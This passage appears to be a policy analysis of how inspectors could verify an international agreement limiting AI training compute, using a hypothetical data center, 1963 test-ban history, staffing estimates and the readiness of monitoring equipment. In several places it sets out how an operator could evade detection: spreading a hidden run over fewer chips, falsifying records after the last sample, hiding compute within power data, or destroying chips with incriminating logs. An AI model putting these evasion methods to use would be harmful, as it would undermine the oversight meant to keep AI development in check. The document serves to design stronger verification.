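If each of Lindmoor's chips saved a snapshot about once a day at random times, a 14-hour run on the whole site would leave a snapshot on about 44 percent of the chips. Reading the logs of six chips would give inspectors a 97 percent chance of finding the run. The operator could try to hide the run by using fewer chips for longer. With 1,000 chips, the run would take 12 days, and inspectors would need to sample about 60 of the site's chips for a 95 percent chance of finding it. With 100 chips, it would take nearly four months, and inspectors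 would need to sample about 600 for the same chance.

If inspectors sample from all the world's chips, the number of samples needed to find a training run of a given size rises as the number of chips grows. The method also depends on logs that the operator can't falsify and a register that includes every chip a violator might use. Even with perfect logs, inspectors might discover a run only after the operator had finished training the model.

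Later work suggests that the engineering is harder than it first seemed. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart still expected that it would take one to five years to develop logging on chips, and one to three years to develop a reliable way to prove that a training record was genuine. Baker and colleagues point out that a random sample of a training run could miss a few transition points where an operator had cheated. They therefore propose also accounting for the site's total computing and restricting the randomness in training.

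*SciCheck* (2026) describes how to keep the sample unpredictable. The developer divides a run into segments and saves the model's state at the start and end of each. After every full pass through the training data, the developer publishes a commitment to those records. The verifier then selects segments with a random number that did not exist before the commitment, such as one derived from the next block in a blockchain. The developer keeps the selected segments and deletes the others, which saves a lot of storage.

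*SciCheck* notes that if the total number of selections is fixed and they are revealed one pass at a time, a developer that has seen the last selection could falsify everything afterwards. Lindmoor's operator could similarly relax after the fourth visit of the year.

Electricity records are a poor substitute for logs. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing could be consistent with a power record. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity, so the record ruled out almost nothing. An operator who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41 percent of declared capacity. Under the most restrictive conditions, which included rerunning the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. At Lindmoor, that would still equal the capacity of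 1,180 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten days.

### How notice changes the odds

Notice lowers q if the host can remove the evidence before inspectors reach it. The safe amount of notice therefore depends on how long removal would take.

Missing chips take a long time to replace. If Lindmoor had secretly lent 5,000 chips to a project in another city, the operator would have to disconnect about 156 racks, truck them back and bring them in through one loading dock. Twitter's movers handled about 230 racks a day, so a well-prepared operator might manage this in a day over a short distance. But satellites might spot the trucks, and a camera at the dock would record the racks coming in. With a day's notice, an operator could return a few servers but would still have difficulty hiding thousands of missing chips.

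A day's notice is far too long for inspectors to reliably catch a forbidden program. The MIRI drafts allow 24 hours' notice for challenge inspections, and in that time Lindmoor could start and finish a run of 10^24 FLOP and still have ten hours to clear the chips. Even two hours would be enough to stop a program and erase it.

If notice reduced q, the chance that a visit during a violation detects it, from 0.8 to 0.1, twelve visits a year would have a 26 percent chance of detecting a three-month violation, down from 91 percent. Restoring the 91 percent chance would take 96 visits a year. Shortening the notice or protecting the evidence would be much cheaper.

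If the logs are protected, stopping the program would not help the operator, because the record of it would remain. The operator might destroy the chips with the most incriminating logs and report them as broken. Inspectors would then have to compare the site's failure rate with the normal rate and require the site to keep its broken chips.

The host may also get warnings the agreement doesn't provide for. If inspectors must apply for a new visa before each trip, the government learns from the application roughly when they will arrive. Multiple-entry visas would avoid this, as would a team already in the country.

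### What resident inspectors would add

A resident inspector could reach Lindmoor's halls within minutes, and the operator would get no advance warning from a flight or visa application. This would make physical changes much harder to hide, because the inspector could see people removing racks, opening servers or running a cable around a network tap. But one person working eight hours a day would leave the site unwatched for the other 16, and Lindmoor could reach 10^24 FLOP in 14. Other inspectors or cameras would have to cover those hours.

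For forbidden computing, q would stay close to zero however often an inspector walked past the racks.

Resident inspectors would be more useful with instruments. The current sensor that Kimpson tested usually detected hidden training within three seconds. An inspector in the building could reach the rack while the program was still running, but one who had to fly in would probably arrive too late. However, Kimpson's monitor was also in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI, and its scores could not distinguish that work from training. The inspector would need access to the code, or a way to rerun the work, to identify the program that set off the alarm.

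Resident inspectors at Lindmoor also could not see what happened at a secret site. After the first 100 days, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use sustained intelligence gathering and direct international verification mainly at secret government projects.

### Three inspections or seven?

Governments could use such formulas to decide how many visits to demand, but the test ban talks suggest that they might not. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to investigate underground tremors that might have been nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgments.

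Statistics at first influenced how many inspections the United States requested. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean (1963) recalled asking for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had estimated no more than 60 such events a year, which would have meant 12 inspections. American scientists expected more events, so the United States wanted up to 20 inspections. It later reduced its demand to between eight and ten, partly because of new seismic research.

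Politics had more influence on what followed. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* records that American policy called for ten inspections when William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, thought six would be acceptable. By April 1963, the official Western demand was seven. The Soviet negotiator had rejected any scientific ratio between inspections and events. A note to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) reports that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote that inspections were unnecessary and that he offered two or three only to reach an agreement.

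A simple calculation shows how the number of inspections the two sides were arguing over affected the chance of detection. If one of 60 unidentified events was a secret test and inspectors chose events at random, three inspections would have had a 5 percent chance of including it, seven a 12 percent chance, and the 12 demanded earlier a 20 percent chance. With five secret tests among the 60, the chances of finding at least one would have been about 23, 47 and 69 percent. Inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious events. Each government would still have had to decide what chance of detection was good enough.

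Dean also told the Soviet negotiator that a quota of two or three inspections a year would really amount to one, because the United States could never risk having none left. After the first inspection, there would always be a debate about whether to use the others.

In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, looked for inspection terms that both governments could accept. He thought internal politics might prevent Khrushchev from accepting more than three inspections. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. Wiesner suggested accepting three inspections anywhere in the country and adding two that the United States could use only in the Kurils. He expected this to deter secret nuclear tests about as well as five inspections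 anywhere.

He also proposed spreading the quotas over five years, with 15 inspections for the whole country and 10 for the Kurils, and yearly limits of four and three. The United States could then have made up to seven inspections in one year, its preferred number, while the average stayed at five a year. This would also have eased Dean's concern, because the United States could have used several inspections in one year and still had some for the next.

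The 1963 treaty left out underground tests. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), seismologists could monitor these tests by the late 1960s as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. By then governments were testing underground instead, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 such tests in the three decades after the talks failed.

An AI agreement could face the same problem even with better statistics. If inspectors had a 91 percent chance of detecting a violation at Lindmoor, opponents could point to the 9 percent chance of missing it. Daley warns that domestic opponents can use such uncertainty to demand more assurance, although Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, advises against planning for the worst case. How much a given chance of detection deters a government also depends on the stakes. A 55 percent chance of being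 caught might deter a government that expected sanctions, but one that expected a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might accept much worse odds.

Negotiators could try something like Wiesner's compromise, with a large quota of inspections for commercial sites such as Lindmoor and a small one for military data centers. But in 1963 a tremor outside the usual earthquake zones would have been highly suspicious in itself, as Kennedy told Khrushchev. A forbidden training run at a military data center might not stand out, and a government that wanted to cheat would probably put it there.

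## Disputes over secrecy, sovereignty and who inspects

A military data center is also where a government would have the most to lose by admitting foreign inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the possible leak of sensitive information as a drawback of its plan. The risk extends to non-military sites, and it depends heavily on who the inspectors are and how long they stay.

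### What a host could lose

Suppose a company trains a leading model at Lindmoor, serves customers from the same halls and does some work for the armed forces. The company's most valuable secret is probably the model's weights. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model fits on a pocket-sized drive, but nobody could memorize it, so guards can protect it fairly well by searching visitors for storage devices. Training methods are harder to protect, because an engineer may remember a clever design after one look at a screen.

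Customers' conversations pass through the servers too, and a visitor with access to network traffic might read them. A sudden rise in the number of chips used for military work might suggest that an operation was coming, even if nobody saw the content of the work. Inspectors would also learn where the guards stand and where the power lines enter, which would help an attacker. The November agreement permits military action as a last resort, so the country that inspected Lindmoor might later bomb it. Finally, an inspector could commit sabotage, for example by damaging a cooling pipe or hiding a small device in a network switch.

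The table compares these risks under four kinds of inspection. The entries are rough judgments about a site like Lindmoor with competent guards and do not come from any of the drafts.

| At risk | Short escorted visit | Surprise visit | Resident inspectors | Fixed instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Low, if guards search for storage devices | Slightly higher | Higher, with months to plant a device | High if raw traffic leaves the site, low if only commitments do |
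| Training methods | Low, if screens are off | Higher, as notes and screens may be in view | Highest, because staff talk and visitors remember | Low, unless the instruments record code |
| Customer data | Low | Low | Low without access to servers | Same as for weights |
| Military workloads | Low, as the host can pause them | Higher | Higher, as busy periods become obvious | Power records may show busy periods |
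| Site security | One look at the layout | Also shows how guards react | Reveals shifts and weak points | Cameras may film the guards all day |
| Sabotage | Few chances | Few chances, but less prepared escorts | Many chances, but few suspects | A hidden flaw could last for years |

Resident inspectors would see the most, but the host could investigate each candidate for months before agreeing to the posting, then rearrange the building so that no screen faced the inspectors' usual route. A surprise team would see far less in total but might arrive before the host had put sensitive documents away.

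The host wants enough notice to hide its secrets, but the inspectors don't want to give it time to hide a violation. Two hours' notice would suit both if the inspectors were only counting chips, because in that time Lindmoor's staff could turn off every screen and lock up their papers but could not replace missing racks. When inspectors are checking software, any notice long enough to protect the host's secrets is also long enough to hide a violation.

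The risk from instruments depends mostly on what information leaves the site. If a neutral data center released one yes-or-no answer about Lindmoor each day, it would reveal at most 365 bits a year, about as much as a 46-character text message. But the host would have to be sure that the devices sent nothing else.

### What the protections cost in detection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules on managed access. In a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way. At Lindmoor, covering the screens would barely hinder inspectors counting chips, but logging off the computers would end any direct check on what the chips were doing.

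Closing part of the building to inspectors would be worse. If the operator could put 5 percent of the racks off limits, it could hide 31 racks with about 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Inspecting the other 594 racks more often wouldn't help. The operator could offer to keep the closed racks switched off, with a trusted meter on their power supply, but that would be useless to a military that needed to use the chips.

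The MIRI drafts require both sides to approve a challenge inspection team. A host could use this rule to keep out people it suspected of spying, but it could also reject the engineers most likely to recognize disguised training. If the list of approved inspectors were short, the host could watch their flights for signs of an inspection. States could reduce these problems by approving a long list in advance and limiting how many names each of them may strike off.

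Requiring escorts can slow an inspection. If inspectors wanted to open 300 servers and each took ten minutes, a team that had to stay with a single escort would need 50 hours. With five escorts, the team could split up and finish in ten. An agreement that requires escorts should therefore specify how many the host must provide. Otherwise, a host could slow an inspection by claiming to be short of staff.

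Limits on what can leave the site protect model weights and customer data well, but they also prevent specialists at home from examining an odd result, so the inspectors' government has to rely on the inspectors' account. Cryptographic commitments would help with part of this, because inspectors could take them home and leave the files at the site.

Together, the protections could make violations considerably harder to detect. Suppose they halved the chance that a visit during a violation detects it, from 80 to 40 percent. Twelve random visits a year would then have a 70 percent chance of catching a three-month violation, down from 91 percent. Inspectors could make up the difference with 24 visits a year, so a host that insists on heavy shielding may end up admitting foreigners twice as often, and each extra visit would give them another look at the site.

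Even then, the two sides would have to trust the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, therefore objects to calling Plan A's verification "trustless." In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, so putting an international body in charge of inspections doesn't guarantee that they won't be used for spying.

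### Who has inspected whom since 1959

States have nevertheless accepted inspectors many times, and a dataset at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre records the terms. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used it during a research event in April 2026 to compare 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. The dataset codes each mechanism by who inspects, its purpose (such as checking an initial declaration or answering a challenge) and the kind of access inspectors get. The team then separated bilateral agreements from multilateral ones.

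States inspected each other under 95 percent of the mechanisms in two-state agreements (58 of 61), but only 53 percent of those in agreements among more states. In the larger agreements, a body created by the treaty ran another 26 percent and an existing outside body ran 21 percent. Such bodies ran only about a fifth of all mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges. Their inspectors tended to get access to wider areas, while states that inspected each other examined particular items in more depth. Inspectors at Lindmoor would need both kinds of access, because wide access would help them find an undeclared server room and deep access would help them detect an altered chip.

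Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used the same dataset but counted 33 treaties. They found that institutions use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Their examples are the IAEA's cameras and seals and the 337 facilities that monitor the world for nuclear tests. They conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as a backup.

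The two teams propose different inspectors. Chennery and colleagues would have governments oversee AI companies directly at first, while states prepare an international inspectorate for the long term. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organization for any treaty among many states. They argue that two countries can inspect each other, but that hundreds of such arrangements would be very hard to coordinate, and that a country can dismiss a rival's findings as political more easily than the organization's. They would also let unusual computing activity trigger challenge inspections automatically, so that no state would have to accuse a violator with a powerful protector.

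These percentages describe what states agreed to, which is weaker evidence about what works. The dataset covers only concluded agreements, so it can't show which inspection demands caused other talks to fail. Each mechanism counts once, whether it led to thousands of visits or none. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent, since drafters often copied from earlier treaties. The finding on remote monitoring may reflect nuclear technology more than who employs the inspectors, because both examples come from nuclear agreements.

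The recommendation that governments oversee companies goes further beyond the data, which cover agreements between states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues concede that the comparison with AI has other flaws. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have also changed little since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

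MIRI's two versions fit the historical pattern. The agreement between two countries uses mutual inspection and the treaty for all states uses an agency, though Lindmoor's owner might not find either arrangement reassuring.

### Open research or minimal disclosure

The Oxford design and managed access are both meant to reveal as little as possible. Plan A would instead let rival companies, foreign governments and ordinary people see nearly all AI research, including code, experiments and training methods. The AI Futures Project calls this total research transparency. Model weights, customer data and some training data would stay secret, even from the companies' own researchers.

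According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would both help audit where new chips go. Their auditors would also make sure that the research data centers kept complete logs. To protect model weights, the plan would limit the data leaving each of these data centers to roughly one megabyte a second and publish a copy of all of it. At that rate, a thief would need about 12 days to send out a trillion weights at one byte each, and anyone could look for them in the published data.

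The AI Futures Project considered more secretive versions. In one, researchers and auditors would work behind a security barrier and release edited reports. In another, they would live at the data center and could neither leave nor communicate with the outside. The group very roughly estimates that 67 percent of new algorithms would leak under full openness, 47 percent with edited reports and 14 percent from the sealed site. The sealed site, the most extreme form of resident inspection, protects training methods best, but the two governments would learn so little that they would have to accept their auditors' conclusions almost entirely on trust.

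The group prefers openness because it fears bad regulation more than it fears leaked algorithms helping secret projects. It also hopes that companies would stop racing for better algorithms if competitors could copy them immediately. Openness would remove the most awkward restriction on an inspector at Lindmoor, since nobody would need to hide the code. It would not protect a military program that the host could not admit to running.

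Ajeya Cotra has tried to learn about AI companies under much tighter rules. She works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and helped produce its 2026 report on the risk of companies losing control of their models. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) writes that METR had to send the companies questions whose connection to that risk was obvious at a glance. It could not make open requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, the companies could redact them, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the full material.

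Cotra thinks total transparency would make it far easier to work out what the rules should be and to check compliance. Outsiders could look for dangers they hadn't thought to ask about, and engineers at rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to point out violations. But she calls total transparency "a very tall order" because the most powerful companies in the world would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

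Cotra's organization, METR, does this kind of auditing, so she knows its weaknesses firsthand, and they count against METR's own approach. Her evidence is strongest for rules that require judgment, such as a ban on dangerous research methods. By contrast, inspectors can check a limit of 10^24 FLOP without learning why a company chose a particular design, provided the instruments work. Negotiators who want to reveal little therefore have a reason to prefer simple numerical limits, even though these are a cruder guide to danger.

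### What companies and governments said in 2026

Some American companies have agreed to admit outsiders on their own terms. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government center test their models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (Desmarais, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*).

Anthropic went further in September, when it offered outside evaluators "permanent access" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would get desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures (Ough 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). They could publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control, including what access they did or didn't receive. Elon Musk and Sam Altman expressed support within hours. By November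 the evaluators had started work, and Anthropic's chief executive was proposing a law that would include such evaluators (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

This is the closest existing arrangement to resident inspection of an AI company, and the right to report a refusal would also help treaty inspectors. But Anthropic invited these evaluators, and they examine its safety practices rather than count chips for a foreign government, so a company that welcomes METR might still refuse a Chinese official.

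September's voluntary White House accord is also a domestic arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. The auditor would assess whether the company's own controls work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

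American officials have been much less receptive to international oversight. When the United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An international agency with the right to enter American data centers would almost certainly draw the same objection. Mutual inspections by two governments might not, though Kratsios did not endorse them.

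China's foreign ministry favors international governance of AI but has also stressed sovereignty. In August, a spokesperson called for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty," according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). In September, another said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither statement mentions inspectors. China could support the UN's role without opening its data centers to UN staff, and Chinese AI companies may not share the ministry's views.

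The United States and China disagreed about the UN's role in overseeing AI before these talks began, as Camp and Bachman (2025) found in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. This could become a dispute about inspectors, with Washington preferring to send its own and Beijing preferring an international body.

Some Americans support preparing anyway. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends using the talks with China to prepare verification measures. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but would keep American controls on chip exports. Anthropic has separately urged the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party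 to catch up. A company with those views might accept Chinese-approved instruments at Lindmoor if they reported only a yes or no, but it would have strong reasons to keep Chinese engineers away from the code.

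## Inspectors, sites and equipment needed

### Counting the sites

Even if governments agreed on who could enter Lindmoor, they would need enough inspectors for every other declared data center. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 74 times Lindmoor's.

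Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers. Two buildings 10 kilometers apart would have separate fences and loading docks, so inspectors would probably have to count them as two sites.

Many sites are also missing from the list. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites then listed held 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If the missing sites were on average a tenth as large as the listed ones, there would be about 1,100 of them. Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news, satellite images and other databases. These sources work well for finding a gigawatt campus but would rarely reveal two racks in a university basement.

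The MIRI drafts would cover those two racks, because the drafts set a threshold of only 16 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the world's deliveries at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If 1 percent of that capacity were in clusters of 50, inspectors would have another 3,000 sites to inspect.

The drafts require small clusters to be consolidated, which would greatly reduce the inspection work. If two inspectors spent one day each quarter at each of the 3,000 small sites, the visits would take 24,000 inspector-days a year. The same 150,000 chips would fit into eight sites the size of Lindmoor, and teams of six could spend five days each quarter at each of these for a total of 960 inspector-days a year. The workload would fall only after the owners had moved their chips, and inspectors would have to watch many of those moves.

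### Staffing 100 sites

Suppose an agency has to inspect 100 data centers, about as many as Epoch AI lists. If six inspectors visit each site for five days every quarter, the visits take 12,000 inspector-days a year. Inspectors also need time for travel, training and reports, so 100 days a year in the field is a reasonable assumption for each. At that rate, the agency would need about 120 inspectors.

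Keeping two people on duty at every site day and night would take about 1,000 inspectors. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and holidays, illness and training raise that to about five. Two posts at Lindmoor would therefore need ten people.

| Arrangement at 100 sites | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|
| Three people for two days, every quarter | 24 |
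| Three people for two days, every month | 72 |
| Six people for five days, every quarter | 120 |
| Two people during weekday office hours | About 240 |
| Six people for five days, every month | 360 |
| One person at all hours | 500 |
| Two people at all hours | 1,000 |

Small teams visiting every month would need fewer inspectors than large teams visiting every quarter. If each visit took six people five days, more than about 33 visits a year would require more staff than two permanent posts. The estimates also depend on how many days a year each inspector can spend in the field. If that were only 60, the large quarterly visits would require 200 people.

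The IAEA has roughly 300 inspectors for some 700 facilities, or fewer than one for every two facilities. The large quarterly visits would require more than one inspector per site, nearly three times the IAEA's rate. Permanent posts would require 1,000 inspectors, more than three times the IAEA's total, for a seventh as many sites. These figures exclude the technicians, analysts, interpreters and managers who would support the inspectors. If the United States and China each insisted on having their own pair at every site, the number of resident inspectors would double to 2,000.

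Different sites would need different teams. If comparing a rack with the register took ten minutes, checking Lindmoor's 625 racks would take 104 working hours. Six people have 240 hours in a five-day visit, which leaves time to check seals, review footage and follow up on missing chips. A site with 74 times as many similar racks would take about 7,700 hours, or 32 full visits. Colossus 2 should take less time because newer chips pack more computing into each rack, but inspectors there could probably still check only a sample of the racks.

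### Why inspections are ready and the strictest audits are not

The April 2026 taxonomy *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce compliance into four levels of readiness. Physical inspection is the only one of its six verification methods at the top level, "currently deployable." The rating draws on a study by Barnett and colleagues, who found no technological hurdle to periodic data center inspections. The taxonomy's main reservation is about labor, which the staffing figures suggest is a serious concern.

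A framework by Brundage and colleagues has four levels, the highest of which adds destructive tests and continuous monitoring to short-notice visits. They consider audits this strict not yet feasible, for both organizational and technical reasons, and the taxonomy adopts their judgment.

Both judgments can be right. A method needs only a working example to qualify as deployable, and an inspector allowed into Lindmoor could count its chips tomorrow. The highest audit level requires much more, because auditors must be confident they would catch an operator who was actively deceiving them. More visits would not give them that confidence without reliable evidence of what the chips had computed.

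Destructive testing would be hard to organize. If inspectors tested a sample of 300 chips and destroyed each one, a single visit to Lindmoor would destroy about $9.4 million worth at 2025 prices, and four visits a year would destroy 6 percent of the site's chips by value. An agreement would have to specify who paid for the destroyed chips, and the agency would need a laboratory that both sides trusted to take them apart. Inspectors would probably save such tests for a few chips that already looked suspicious.

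### Equipment in late 2026

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers developing better equipment as a small group. According to IFP, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by an optimistic count. More could probably join from neighboring fields. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop in May on how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

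The table combines the taxonomy's ratings with what developers have reported since.

| Equipment | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, seals and site power meters | In use | Can't identify what the chips are computing |
| Software that recognizes training from power and network data | 95 percent accurate in cooperative tests | Little testing against disguised training |
| Location checks that time a chip's replies | Basic version possible soon | Tamper-resistant version needs more research |
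| Network taps combined with reruns | Pilot on one rack | Unproven across a whole site |
| Purpose-built computation meters inside chips | No working prototype | Years from wide use |

The measures in the first row are enough to show that Lindmoor's hardware is in place, or that the site is off. At a running site, a change in power use proves little by itself, because idle time and maintenance also reduce power use. According to Epoch AI, they are part of the reason the average AI data center draws only 60 to 80 percent of its capacity.

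Location checks would be cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that setting up a network of several dozen servers and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. The network would help inspectors trace chips that had left Lindmoor, but it would not show what the chips still there were being used for.

Meters inside the chips would be more useful but will take far longer. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters exist for debugging, and an operator with access to the chip's firmware might be able to falsify them. The taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and another four years for them to spread widely enough. If serious work began now, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

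*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots under way in 2026. Amodo is building a system that taps the network of a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of its work. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the instruments. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This makes the results more credible, because developers testing their own devices have a reason to choose easy tests.

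But one rack is a very small part of Lindmoor's 625. A larger site has more cables to tap, repairs to supervise and kinds of work to rerun, and its operator has more places to hide something. A successful pilot would show that the method works under test conditions, but governments would still need to try it in a busy data center before they relied on it for an agreement.

### Whether a deal now would require a shutdown

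With this equipment, governments that signed an agreement today could count Lindmoor's chips but not reliably check how they are used. IFP concludes that governments would probably have to resort to intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. It warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty would be cheaper and more likely if the instruments were closer to ready.

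Verifying a shutdown would take few inspectors. If two inspectors spent a day each month checking the meters and seals at each of 100 idle sites, the agency would need 24. Satellites could help between visits, because a working data center gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of large sites from commercial satellite images, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

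The owners would pay most of the cost. Lindmoor's chips are worth about $625 million, and if they stay useful for five years, each idle day wastes about $340,000. Ten resident inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which is less than the cost of nine idle days. The owner would probably be glad to pay for them if their presence kept the site open.

The presence of inspectors alone should not satisfy a rival government. They would also need to read the code or rerun some of the work, which could expose the host's secrets. Alternatively, the operator could keep some services running by removing the fast connections between racks.

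The case for a shutdown is therefore strongest when an agreement bans training and the host refuses to let anyone see its code. It is weaker when a government will accept more intrusive inspections or slower networks. Training is harder to verify than inference, as Lui notes, so sites that serve customers could probably reopen long before those that train new models.

### Planning for less than the worst case

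The equipment an agreement needs also depends on how determined a cheater it must withstand. Panda and his co-author James McKeon, both experienced in nuclear weapons policy, advise AI researchers to avoid worst-case planning. They argue that uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities can push governments into costly responses. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never really left American strategic planning.

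They also think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expect the same for AI. If they are right, better instruments will help only if they make governments more willing to accept inspections. A network tap that kept Lindmoor's code secret might do that, but securing the same tap against an even more capable attacker might not, particularly if the extra work delayed an agreement by several years.

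*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reaches a similar conclusion on technical grounds. A government with a specialized laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be implausibly expensive. The paper therefore recommends using hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals do, instead of waiting for hardware that nobody can defeat. A flaw introduced at the factory would be more dangerous, because all 20,000 chips at Lindmoor might contain it and inspectors would still find that the chips matched and the seals were intact.

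Panda and McKeon's advice suits a limit with a safety margin better than it suits the ban sought by MIRI's drafters, who think a single failure could be fatal. But demanding near certainty is also risky, because if governments won't start without it, data centers may have no inspectors in the meantime.

Panda and McKeon also distinguish the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear programs from arms control agreements, in which rivals verify each other's promises. Verification under arms control agreements varies enormously. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was extremely intrusive, while the nuclear test ban's monitoring system works entirely from a distance. An agency covering every country might reasonably use the IAEA's staffing as a guide, but an agreement between the United States and China could need far more or far fewer people.

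They urge researchers to do the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange of verification experts. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, is a good precedent. American and Chinese engineers could fit the same instruments to one small cluster in each country. Neither government would have to open a site like Lindmoor, and both would learn which instruments the other was prepared to trust.

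### Trials and training

Under IFP's detailed plan for trials, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, would lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would find test hardware for researchers, who often can't afford their own, since a single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million. It would also offer prizes and coordinate the building of a pilot data center whose work outsiders could verify. American intelligence specialists would test the verification there by looking for ways to cheat.

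The most useful part of the plan for inspectors is a contest built around mock agreements. Companies or national AI institutes would each run real AI work on a small cluster and promise to follow certain rules. They could win prizes by breaking the rules without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken them. Each cluster would use less than one megawatt, enough for roughly 770 H100s.

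Such a contest could replace some of the guesswork in estimates of detection. Most of the figures for Lindmoor assume that a visit during a violation has an 80 percent chance of revealing it. If inspectors in the contest caught 16 of 20 violations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent, so the teams would have to play many rounds. They would also have to try different kinds of cheating, because a method that reliably finds missing chips may fail to find disguised training.

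To prepare for undeclared sites, IFP also recommends that US intelligence agencies get better at finding large foreign concentrations of chips and determining what they are used for, partly because governments might want an agreement before the new instruments are ready. In talks with China, American officials would discuss which verification technologies to use and whether the two countries or a third party should do the auditing. Other countries with AI institutes would develop their own expertise. Their cooperation would matter because both American and Chinese developers use large amounts of computing abroad.

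None of IFP's 23 recommendations would create a corps of inspectors, which is surprising because governments could start physical inspections sooner than any other verification method. Data center technicians could learn to check serial numbers and seals fairly quickly, but it would be harder to find people who can recognize forbidden research in a company's code. Large quarterly visits to 100 sites would require 120 inspectors, more than twice as many people as IFP counts in the whole field of technical verification.

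Mock agreements could help train the 120 inspectors. They would make up 20 teams of six, and a single test cluster could give every team a week of practice in about five months. Instructors could remove chips, break seals and hide training runs, then show each team what it had missed.
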